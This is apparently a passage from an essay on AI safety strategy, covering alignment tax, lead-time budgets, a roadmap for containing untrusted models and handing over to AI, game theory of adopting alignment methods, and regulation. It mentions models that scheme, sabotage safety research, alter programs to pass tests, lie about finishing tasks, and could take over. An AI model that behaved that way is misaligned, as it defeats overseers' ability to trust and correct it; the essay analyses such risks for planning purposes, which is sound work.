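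Christiano divides the work into reducing the tax and paying it, according to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry. Researchers can reduce the tax by speeding up the development of algorithms that are already fairly easy to align, or by making the algorithms in use easier to align. Getting it paid means persuading a single developer to accept it, or helping a group coordinate so that all of them do. A large enough reduction can make it possible for a developer to pay. If a safety method takes three months and the leader is two months ahead, cutting the method to six weeks lets the leader use it and stay in front, but cutting it to ten weeks would still leave the leader behind.

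Some alignment work needs little extra training data. In Anthropic's experiment, three million tokens of ethical advice sharply reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour, whereas developers train a frontier model on trillions. Delaying a release is a bigger sacrifice. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and in a post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei estimated that the company had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the company's own rough estimate, and it covers the delay rather than the work of training a model to be aligned, but both use up the same few months of lead.

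### A budget of months

A simple formula shows how much safety research a leader can buy by pausing:

research gained = (lead time − reserve) × speed-up from AI labour

The reserve is the part of the lead that the developer keeps for after the pause, so that whoever is then in charge doesn't have to rush. The speed-up is how much faster safety research goes when AI does much of it. A developer that has a six-month lead, reserves two months, and works three times as fast as people alone gets (6 − 2) × 3 = 12 months' worth of research.

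A one-month lead is too short for the same reserve. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from Redwood Research, a group that studies the risks of misaligned AI, suggests that a reserve of about a month might be enough if everything before it has gone well. That would leave no time for research. If the developer cut the reserve to two weeks, it would gain six weeks' worth of research. So a lead one-sixth as long allows at most an eighth as much research, with a quarter of the reserve.

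The speed-up is easy to overestimate. Suppose a quarter of the work is human judgement, which goes no faster than before, and AIs do the rest ten times as fast. The whole project then goes only about three times as fast, and even infinitely fast AIs could not make it go more than four times as fast.

Recent leads look more like the second case than the first. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. That was five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI, or a little over four months of progress at the usual rate. Yet by 17 November, Epoch AI had reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The size of a lead depends on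 the measure, though. On tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work and graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra was still 17 percentage points behind.

A real six-month lead would be large. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. At that rate, a rival six months behind has a horizon about a third as long. If the leader's model has a horizon of 27 hours, the rival's has a horizon of eight or nine hours. A one-month lead would be small, since the rival's horizon would be about 22 hours.

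These comparisons cover only released models, so a leader planning a pause has to guess how capable its rivals' unreleased models are. If it believes it is six months ahead and pauses for four, but is actually three months ahead, a rival will pass it a month before the pause ends.

### A plan for a lead of a few months

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, sorts plans by how much time is available. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years. Under Plan B, the American government secures one to three years. Plan C has only a responsible company's existing lead of two to nine months. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, where there is the least will to act.

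Greenblatt has also written a roadmap for Plan C with Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, as a supplement to *AI 2040*. This one allows for a lead of one to twelve months, and they call it a very rough draft. They assume that the company's leaders will make very large sacrifices to reduce the risk of takeover, such as slowing down for several months, but are still inclined to accept a large risk for a better chance of winning.

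The first phase, preparation, has already begun. AI systems are still too weak to be a major existential danger by themselves or to transform safety research. The phase ends when AI roughly triples the labour going into AI research. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* gives an imaginary company called Magma similar advice for this period. Magma should increase its AI capabilities aggressively and spend most of its safety resources on raising awareness of the risks, preparing to use AI for safety research, and building extreme security. Racing now in order to be safe later makes sense only if the company does later use its lead for safety. The drawback in the meantime is that being ahead accelerates the whole field, as Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

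In the second phase, mitigation, AI systems are very useful but also capable enough that scheming becomes a serious concern. The company has to contain models it cannot yet trust while learning to get good safety work out of them. It also uses them to gain more time. For example, the models might develop technology for checking compliance with international agreements, or help show the danger to governments that could extend the company's lead.

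The third phase is the pause, which uses up most of the lead. Greenblatt and Larsen would stop raising general capability once an AI was capable enough that, if it were aligned, it could run both AI development and safety research by itself. The AI does not have to be aligned when the pause begins, because the pause is for aligning it.

Greenblatt and Larsen choose this point because time is worth more there than earlier. Four months of research is worth six at one and a half times the normal speed, and twelve at three times. Researchers can also study systems closer to the ones they are worried about. Going further would add less, because the AI already has the general ability it needs for the handoff, and a more capable one would be harder to contain. They also expect human understanding to be the bottleneck by then. A smarter AI might produce research faster, but it would have to wait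 while people checked the results.

This reasoning assumes that the company can reach the threshold without too much going wrong, because its containment measures keep the risk before that point low compared with the risk after it. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some risk of losing control before the threshold in exchange for more time once the company reaches it. If a model has already sabotaged the research or the training of its successor by then, the company will spend its pause studying misleading evidence.

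They would change the timing in some circumstances. A company with an unusually large lead could pause sooner and still have enough time at the threshold. If a rival country advances mainly by stealing the leader's models and algorithms, the leader loses very little of its lead by slowing down, because the rival slows down too. The leader might then move only as fast as the rival could alone. But if containment and alignment methods turn out to work well on smarter systems, the company may reasonably continue past the threshold before handing over.

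### Handing over

The fourth phase begins with the handoff. From then on, AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to do this badly, raising capabilities too quickly but delaying the handoff, out of a misplaced wish to stay involved, until people are too slow to follow what is happening. The AIs would then be in charge without anyone having decided that they were ready. A deliberate handoff would at least give the company an occasion to test them first.

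Redwood Research hopes that at that moment the AIs will be in what Greenblatt calls a "basin of good deference", meaning that they are aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the AIs they build will be more so. They do not have to be perfect, because each generation would then repair some of the faults it inherited. If each generation removes a fifth of the remaining faults, about a tenth are left after ten generations, but if each adds a tenth, there are about two and a half times as many as at the start. A small difference in the first AIs could therefore determine whether faults decrease or increase from one generation to the next.

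An AI needs more than good intentions to be in the basin. A sincerely helpful AI could still make a catastrophic strategic mistake or, as Bowkis and colleagues feared, pass on an error in research that people cannot properly check. The models' poor results in *TASTE* are not encouraging. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. If the basin does not exist, people could still give AIs other tasks, but not the job of making later AIs trustworthy.

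The alignment tax continues after the handoff, but the AIs now bear it. Redwood Research measures it by comparing the effort needed to keep each new generation in the basin with the effort needed to make that generation more capable. The effort to keep it in the basin might be negligible by comparison, or ten times as large. If staying safe takes three extra months, the AIs need to start three months ahead or gain the time as they go, for example by coordinating with rivals. Greenblatt estimates that, given a good start, the AIs would have perhaps a greater than 90% chance of managing with a small or moderate lead, such as a month.

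That number leaves out most of the difficulty. A good start means that the first AIs are not scheming and are competent at work nobody can properly check. Redwood Research's analysis mostly leaves scheming for separate treatment. The month's reserve is reasonable for a developer that has met both conditions, but one that is unsure whether it has met them has a strong reason to spend that month on further tests. It cannot know beforehand which use of the month would reduce the risk more.

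### Letting a rival go first, and how the plan ends

A leader that doubts it can hand over to AI safely could stop increasing capability and let its rivals overtake it. Greenblatt and Larsen call this self-immolation. The company would put all its resources into safety and offer the results to whichever developer does hand over. Giving up its lead would also send governments and competitors a signal that is hard to fake.

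The usual objection to stopping alone is that the rival would do worse. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader uses illustrative numbers to explain why Anthropic refuses to do it. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does, stopping lowers the chance of a good outcome, unless the safety work that Anthropic could then do and give away would raise the rival's chance above 80%. That depends on the rival using the work. Greenblatt and Larsen think it may well not, but they warn that this argument is convenient for any company that wants to stay ahead. They think stopping to do this work is very unlikely to be politically feasible inside a company, because chief executives will push hard to keep their lead. Yet they also find it plausible that people will look back on it as the obviously right choice.

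Another option is to speed up human minds, most plausibly by running detailed simulations of human brains on computers, so that people could keep up with the work. Greenblatt tentatively estimates that this would take three to five years with powerful AI and an enormous budget. A company with a few months' lead would have almost no chance of finishing in time.

If the handoff goes well, the leader's AIs still have to prevent anyone else from creating a misaligned superintelligence. Greenblatt and Larsen sketch four ways this could end. The leading project may find an alignment method that works at every level of capability and is little enough of a burden for competitors to adopt. It may outrace them, or stop them by sabotage. Or it may get governments to bar other projects or require everyone to use the method despite the burden. The size of that burden, called the alignment tax, largely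 determines which of these outcomes are feasible. Competitors in a hard race will adopt a method with almost no tax, but if the tax stays high, sharing the method achieves little unless someone also makes them use it.

Greenblatt and Larsen write that takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome under the plan. A company with so little time will sometimes have to go ahead despite substantial danger, because waiting would be riskier still, and it will often not know how large the danger is. Greenblatt and Larsen also expect companies to act much less reasonably than this in practice. The roadmap is therefore best read as advice for a company that has too little time, and as an argument for getting more.

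### What companies have published and done

Published company strategies are much less specific than this. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies on safety, searched the public documents of eight developers and found no plan that put numerical limits on the risk of losing control of AI or failing to align it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had regularly updated their research and planning, but the institute found no explicit strategy from any of the three for keeping artificial general intelligence aligned or under control. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no public policy on existential risk.

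At the time, all three of the more advanced companies had promised to pause training or deployment if a model reached certain capabilities before adequate safeguards were ready. Such a promise specifies when a company should pause, but not how long it could do so before a close rival caught up, or what it would do if the safeguards still weren't ready by then.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, an essay on the EA Forum, calls Google's April 2025 plan the best from any frontier company. It lists eight conditions that the plan depends on and concludes that the plan fails if any one of them does not hold. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight would hold is only 43%. The conditions are probably not independent, so the true figure could be much higher. Even so, a company that published its estimate for each condition would show outsiders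 where its plan was weakest.

Companies have made some costly choices without a complete plan. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, followed in November. It gives the company time to improve the next model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay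 if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Losing six weeks of work would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead and more than all of a one-month lead. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so losing six weeks would now set the company back about as far as losing twelve weeks would have then.

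The delay, though, does little to postpone dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the delay holds up one training run while Anthropic's other research and development continues.

Anthropic may also be getting more safety work done in that time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related projects, and is now moving over a hundred more, including some senior technical leaders. If the latest group stays, it will add over a hundred person-years of safety work annually and leave fewer people to work on capabilities. That probably matters more than when the next training run starts.

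Anthropic's other experiment looks more useful for slowing AI development. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work immediately. The AI Futures Project estimates that keeping this rule throughout the period of rapid acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The rule applies to every new model, so its effect accumulates. It also gives safety researchers the best available assistant two weeks before capability researchers get it, which raises the speed-up in the time budget for safety research alone.

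Outsiders cannot confirm much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company also decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research under the 14-day rule. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was moving on to the next stage as usual. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, provides some evidence for the delay beyond the essay. In it, the company had already told investors about a pretraining delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The company also warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors.

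The larger disagreement is about whether a company's own lead can give it enough time to make AI safe. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland replies that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China, and so probably an international agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain why Anthropic should be able to build AI safely, or how it would find out that it could not. This is a serious gap, because Anthropic can act on its promise to stop only if it has a way to find out that AI cannot be built safely.

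Many people inside the companies share these worries. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. The letter, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes intense competitive pressure on every company not to slow down alone. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that by late November, many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

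Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but as Anthropic told Axios, keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, the most dangerous period comes when a company uses its best models internally to do safety research and build their successors. A company that releases nothing could go through that whole period while its rivals and the public still judged its lead by an older model.

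## How the solution reaches the other developers

A company that keeps its best models to itself may also be the only one that knows how to align them. Adoption requires every other frontier developer to get that knowledge and use it. Gleave (2025) pointed out in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that for many risks, the world is only as safe as its least safe model. The number of developers at or near the frontier was also growing, even though training runs had become more expensive and companies more secretive.

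### What a rival needs

A rival first needs access to the method. If the leader publishes it, everyone gets it at once, including developers the leader has never dealt with. The leader may hesitate to publish, because a method that makes AI do what people want often makes it a better product too. Licensing would let the leader attach conditions, such as a right to inspect how the method is working, but a rival can refuse a licence.

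The method also has to work on the rival's models, which have different training data and perhaps a different design. For instance, Anthropic's training on ethical advice relied heavily on Claude's constitution, so a rival would need its own constitution and a model able to apply it.

Ordinary engineers could probably apply the solution from a complete manual, but if the manual has gaps, a developer needs people who can tell why the method isn't working and what to change. Some developers have few such people. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine developers, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

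Finally, everyone else needs proof that the rival applied the method. A company can announce a training procedure and then skip part of it when a deadline is close, and outsiders can't easily tell from the finished model. They need to see training records or test the models that the company uses internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot of this kind, covering one month, in which METR assessed the risk from misaligned agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such access is still unusual. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing relates to internal use, and that testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

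How often a rival needs all this depends on the method. *Alignment is not enough*, an essay about an imaginary company that builds the first aligned AGI, distinguishes two kinds of solution. The first works on any deep-learning model, however capable. The second is valid only up to some level of capability, for example because it relies on the model being unable to deceive its inspectors. The essay considers the second kind more plausible for now. But every competitor has a commercial reason to push its model beyond the level where the solution is valid.

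Developers have to adopt a universal method only once, but they have to apply a limited one again for each generation. Suppose five developers each have a 95% chance of applying the method properly on any one occasion, independently of the others. If they have to apply it once, the chance that all five succeed is 77%. If they have to apply it for each of four generations, the chance that all five succeed every time is 36%.

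### A game with two developers

Even a developer that has everything it needs may decide not to use the method. The following game, with purely illustrative numbers, shows why.

Two equally able developers race to build the first takeover-capable AI. Each values winning without a catastrophe at 1 and any other outcome at 0, so its expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by the chance that there is no catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if neither developer adopts the safety method, 10% if one does and 2% if both do. If both or neither adopt it, each has a 50% chance of winning.

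If neither developer adopts the method, each gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If both adopt it, each gets 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. If only one adopts it, the payoffs depend on how much the method slows that developer down. If it slows the developer a lot, its chance of winning might fall to 30%. It then gets 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the other developer gets 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If the method slows the developer only slightly, it might still win 48% of the time.

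| A developer's payoff | If the rival skips | If the rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive method: adopt | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Expensive method: skip | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Cheap method: adopt | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Cheap method: skip | 0.40 | 0.47 |

When the method is expensive, each developer does better by skipping it, whatever the rival does. Both therefore skip it and get 0.40, even though each would get 0.49 if both adopted it. When the method is cheap, each does better by adopting it, whatever the rival does, and the risk falls to 2% without any agreement.

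Both developers adopt the solution once a lone adopter's chance of winning reaches about 45%. So each will give up only about four or five percentage points of its chance of winning, even though adoption by both would cut the risk tenfold. Neither will give up more because the adopter alone reduces its chance of winning, while its rival also benefits from the lower risk. Work to reduce the adopter's disadvantage may therefore seem useless for a long time. Raising a lone adopter's chance from 30% to 44% changes neither developer's decision, but raising it to 46% makes both adopt.

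Developers may also underestimate the danger. Suppose both think the three risks are a tenth of their true size: 2%, 1% and 0.2%. Then even the cheap method seems not worth adopting. A developer expects a payoff of 0.475 from adopting it alone, against 0.490 if neither adopts, and skipping it also seems better if the rival adopts. Both skip it and unknowingly face the full 20% risk. If only one is mistaken, the other still adopts the cheap method, and the risk is 10%.

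For adopting the expensive method to be better in every case, the risks would have to rise to a little more than 3.3 times their original size, to about 67%, 34% and 7%. It would be easier to make losing less bad. If coming second in a race that ended safely were worth 70% as much as winning, both developers would adopt even the expensive method at the original risks. An arrangement to share the gains from AI could therefore increase adoption as much as a technical advance.

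### How far self-interest goes

According to one optimistic argument, developers will adopt alignment methods without pressure from rivals or governments, because nobody can profitably deploy an unaligned AI. Boards, customers and officials will want to be confident that a very powerful system is safe, and a company that can't convince them won't be able to sell it. If this is right, a lone adopter's chance of winning is above 50%, and adopting is profitable even for a developer that thinks there is no risk.

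Gleave's example of a solution that has already spread to other developers is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. No law requires it, but every developer uses it because one that didn't would be at a disadvantage. Gleave wants safety researchers to aim for methods that are just as useful.

Commercial pressure works best on faults that customers notice. Some coding agents have altered programs to pass tests without making the programs work as intended. Companies have worked hard to stop this because it makes their products less useful, but Gleave's engineers still often ran into it. Many buyers would accept a slightly less capable model that didn't lie about having finished a task, but they can't see how models compare on this.

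A model with hidden aims could be an excellent product until it had a chance to act on them. Its developer could also profit from it without selling it, by using it to build the next model. A method that only makes AI look safe might do harm. *When is AI safety research harmful* sets out the argument that people are more likely to deploy an AI that does what they want, so if true safety is very hard to achieve, they will deploy more systems they wrongly think are safe.

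Large customers such as banks and government departments could refuse to buy from a developer that doesn't let auditors see how it trained its models, even if the models behave well. Insurers could charge such a developer more, and they have good reason to when they cover losses such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers. But no premium can reflect a catastrophe that leaves nobody to make a claim. Customers' demands also don't reach a model that a developer keeps for internal use.

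### What has spread so far

Frontier safety policies, in which developers set out how they will test for severe risks and respond to them, are the best evidence of how a safety practice spreads. Developers adopted them quickly for a voluntary measure. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

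Developers have adopted some parts of these policies more widely than others. All twelve policies include safeguards for deployment, and eleven cover protecting a model's weights from theft. Only eight give conditions for halting development, and seven include a commitment to test models in ways that bring out their full capabilities. Three, from Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, list misalignment or loss of control among the threats they cover. The comparison is partly out of date. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2, the one compared, with version 3.4, which does address models that have dangerous goals of their own.

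Companies have also been slow to copy one another's best ideas. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of twelve developers and found that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their most demanding commitment, a promise to pause on their own. In some cases, a pause now depends on what competitors do. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety policies everywhere. A more sympathetic reading, based on the game, is that promising to pause only if others do is sensible when pausing alone puts a company at a disadvantage. But such a promise works only if each company can check on the others. Anthropic and OpenAI have both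 endorsed the option of a joint, verifiable pause, but neither has defined what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide.

None of the twelve policies in METR's comparison comes from a Chinese company. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that made the Seoul commitment but had published no policy, and three of them are Chinese (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, now called Z.ai). In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no published policy from Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or the French company Mistral. A developer can take precautions without publishing a policy. Reviewers noted that Alibaba Cloud was more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and that Z.ai had built some safety research into its products. Chinese developers also work under their government's rules, but the reviewers criticised relying on those rules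 alone as "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk.

Several of these companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish the weights. A user can then try to train away any alignment method the developer applied. Gleave therefore calls for safeguards that resist tampering, and considers filtering dangerous material out of the training data promising. Resisting tampering is a much harder standard than a closed model has to meet, because the person who holds the weights may want to remove the safeguards.

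A good safety device can take many years to spread even when there is no rival to persuade, as happened with American nuclear weapons. In 1972, engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, developed a system that keeps stray electricity from setting off a warhead in a fire or a crash. The first weapon with the system entered service in 1977. In 1990, a congressional panel under the physicist Sidney Drell found that only about half of the stockpile had it. One government owned all the weapons, but refitting the old ones cost money and took them out of service.

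Passing a device to another country can be harder still. In 2007, David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* that the American government had decided, for legal reasons, not to share its coded weapon locks with Pakistan. The Pakistanis suspected that American technology might contain a secret kill switch. An AI developer could have a similar suspicion about training data written by a competitor's model.

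### Agreements between competitors

Both developers in the game would do better if they could agree to adopt the method. The nearest thing to such an agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, signed it around the end of September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls on how models behave during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

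The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called its standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

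Outside auditors could supply some of the missing proof. But the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so good reports on two companies may mean quite different things. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's AI task force, has said that the government won't simply take the companies' word. In an interview covered in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that officials could keep the ability to verify compliance themselves.

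Agreements between competitors also carry a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under American antitrust law. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging a slower pace and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their central argument, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, but object to companies doing so collectively (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

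On this view, a leader could publish an alignment method, and each rival could decide separately to use it. That is enough when the method adds little work. When it adds a lot, both developers skip it if they decide separately, and an agreement to accept three months of extra work looks very much like an agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs' rule would therefore forbid coordination when adoption most depends on it.

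Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one to start work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Informal guidance from regulators might be enough for sharing test results and methods, but companies would probably want firmer protection before promising each other that they would delay a model.

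### What the law requires

The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for regulation. A law can require every developer it covers to adopt a method at the same time, which a private agreement may not do, so that no developer falls behind its competitors by going first.

Existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy and follow it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and regularly send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state. Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable levels of risk and to assess a model fully before putting it on the market.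 These rules give outsiders commitments to check, but they let each developer choose its own alignment method.

The EU now has the strongest means of enforcement. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). In the game, skipping the expensive method gains a developer up to 14% of the value of winning. For a company that hopes to dominate the world economy, a fine of 3% of one year's turnover would not outweigh that gain, but exclusion from the European market might.

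Nobody outside the US system for releasing AI models can fully describe how it works. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited companies to submit their most advanced models for testing before release and ruled out mandatory approval. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, after Amazon researchers had reportedly got around the safeguards on one of them, Fable 5. It lifted the controls on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to coordinate with the government on future models. By then OpenAI was waiting for approval to release GPT-5.6, and Lee (2026) concluded in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the treatment of Anthropic had become general policy.

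Critics object mainly to the government's secrecy and discretion. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* complains that officials can suspend a product with little warning under criteria the public has never seen. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the June order seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. In October, the government still had not published its framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear even which models the framework covers. A government that can block a release has the power to make developers align their models, but the secrecy seriously hinders adoption because developers can't work towards a standard they aren't allowed to read. In addition, the dispute over Fable 5 was about misuse by hackers, and a model could pass every check for such misuse and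 still be unaligned.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would give the system a legal basis. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

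The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use, and would require models to meet government standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would also give insurers a strong reason to ask how a company aligns its models. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect ban fully automated AI research.

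This is the best of the three for adoption, because it covers the period when a company uses a dangerous model only internally and because a binding standard applies to every competitor at once. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but the main drawback is that most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR has measured, it will have grown 32-fold by then.

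Developers will also try to influence which laws pass and what they say. OpenAI has called for mandatory testing before release, and The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that this reflects business interests as well as real concern, since large companies can most easily bear the cost. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make the release of a dangerous model legally harder to stop.

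Even a strong American law would leave gaps. According to *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026), the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Congress could keep a Chinese company's products out of the American market, but it could not make the company align the models it uses in China. That would take a treaty or leverage over its chip supply.

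## Why an aligned AI does not by itself prevent an unaligned one

Even if every frontier developer adopts a sound alignment method, a company that reaches the frontier later could leave it out.

### Barten's argument

*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (Otto Barten, 2023) starts from the premise that building a safe AI does not remove anyone's ability to build an unsafe one. An AI that only answers questions might be harmless, but Barten recalls Yudkowsky's remark that a sponge is harmless too, and neither would stop another laboratory from building an unsafe AI. Barten then assumes that someone will eventually build one, by mistake or on purpose, and that a single unsafe AI may be enough to take control from humanity permanently.

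*Six thoughts on AI safety* argues that humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence. A commenter replied that the aligned AIs would then need a workable defence against every dangerous technology the misaligned one might develop, which is a lot to prove. Barten's argument doesn't require certainty that one unaligned AI would be enough to destroy humanity. If there is a fair chance that it would be, and the loss would be permanent, people have good reason to prevent the first one.

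Barten names three ways to keep people safe from unaligned AI. The first aligned superintelligence could carry out a pivotal act, such as disabling the chips that others would need, and might have to keep doing so indefinitely. States could use regulation, for as long as necessary, to keep AI from anyone who might run it without adequate safety. Or defence could prove stronger than offence, so that aligned AIs could protect people from any unaligned AI that somebody builds. Barten also expects hybrids of these, and perhaps other options nobody has thought of.

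In 2023, Barten saw no sign that the leading companies were planning a pivotal act, and guessed that offence would beat defence. That left regulation as the way to prevent unaligned AI. Rules strong enough to keep dangerous AI from everyone except a few trusted laboratories could also keep it from those laboratories. If states could enforce such rules for as long as necessary, humanity would be safe from AI takeover without solving alignment. Barten concluded that people who want to prevent an existential catastrophe should put regulation ahead of alignment. Industry could do the alignment work, since aligned AI would be so valuable, and should have to prove that its AI is safe.

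Barten is right that alignment is insufficient, but the argument is weak where it claims that aligning an AI would not reduce existential risk at all. The first takeover-capable AI will probably come from one of the trusted laboratories, and if it is unaligned, there may be no later AIs to regulate. Extending the rules to those laboratories would remove that danger, but it would be difficult because they have more money and political influence than anyone else the rules would cover, and governments want what they are building.

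### What an aligned AI would change

Aligned AI could also make each of the exits easier. A pivotal act requires an AI that does what its owners ask without doing anything worse. Regulators could use trustworthy AIs to look for hidden projects and check that developers follow the rules. On defence, one commenter on Barten's essay argues that an aligned AI could expand industry until no later AI could close the gap in resources, even if it caught up technologically.

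Barten doubts that people would allow this. An aligned AI has to respect its users' wishes, and most people would be frightened to see an alien power building an industrial base beyond their control, whatever its makers said about its values. They would probably want to restrain it. Also, an AI just capable enough to take over the world might not be able to build that base.

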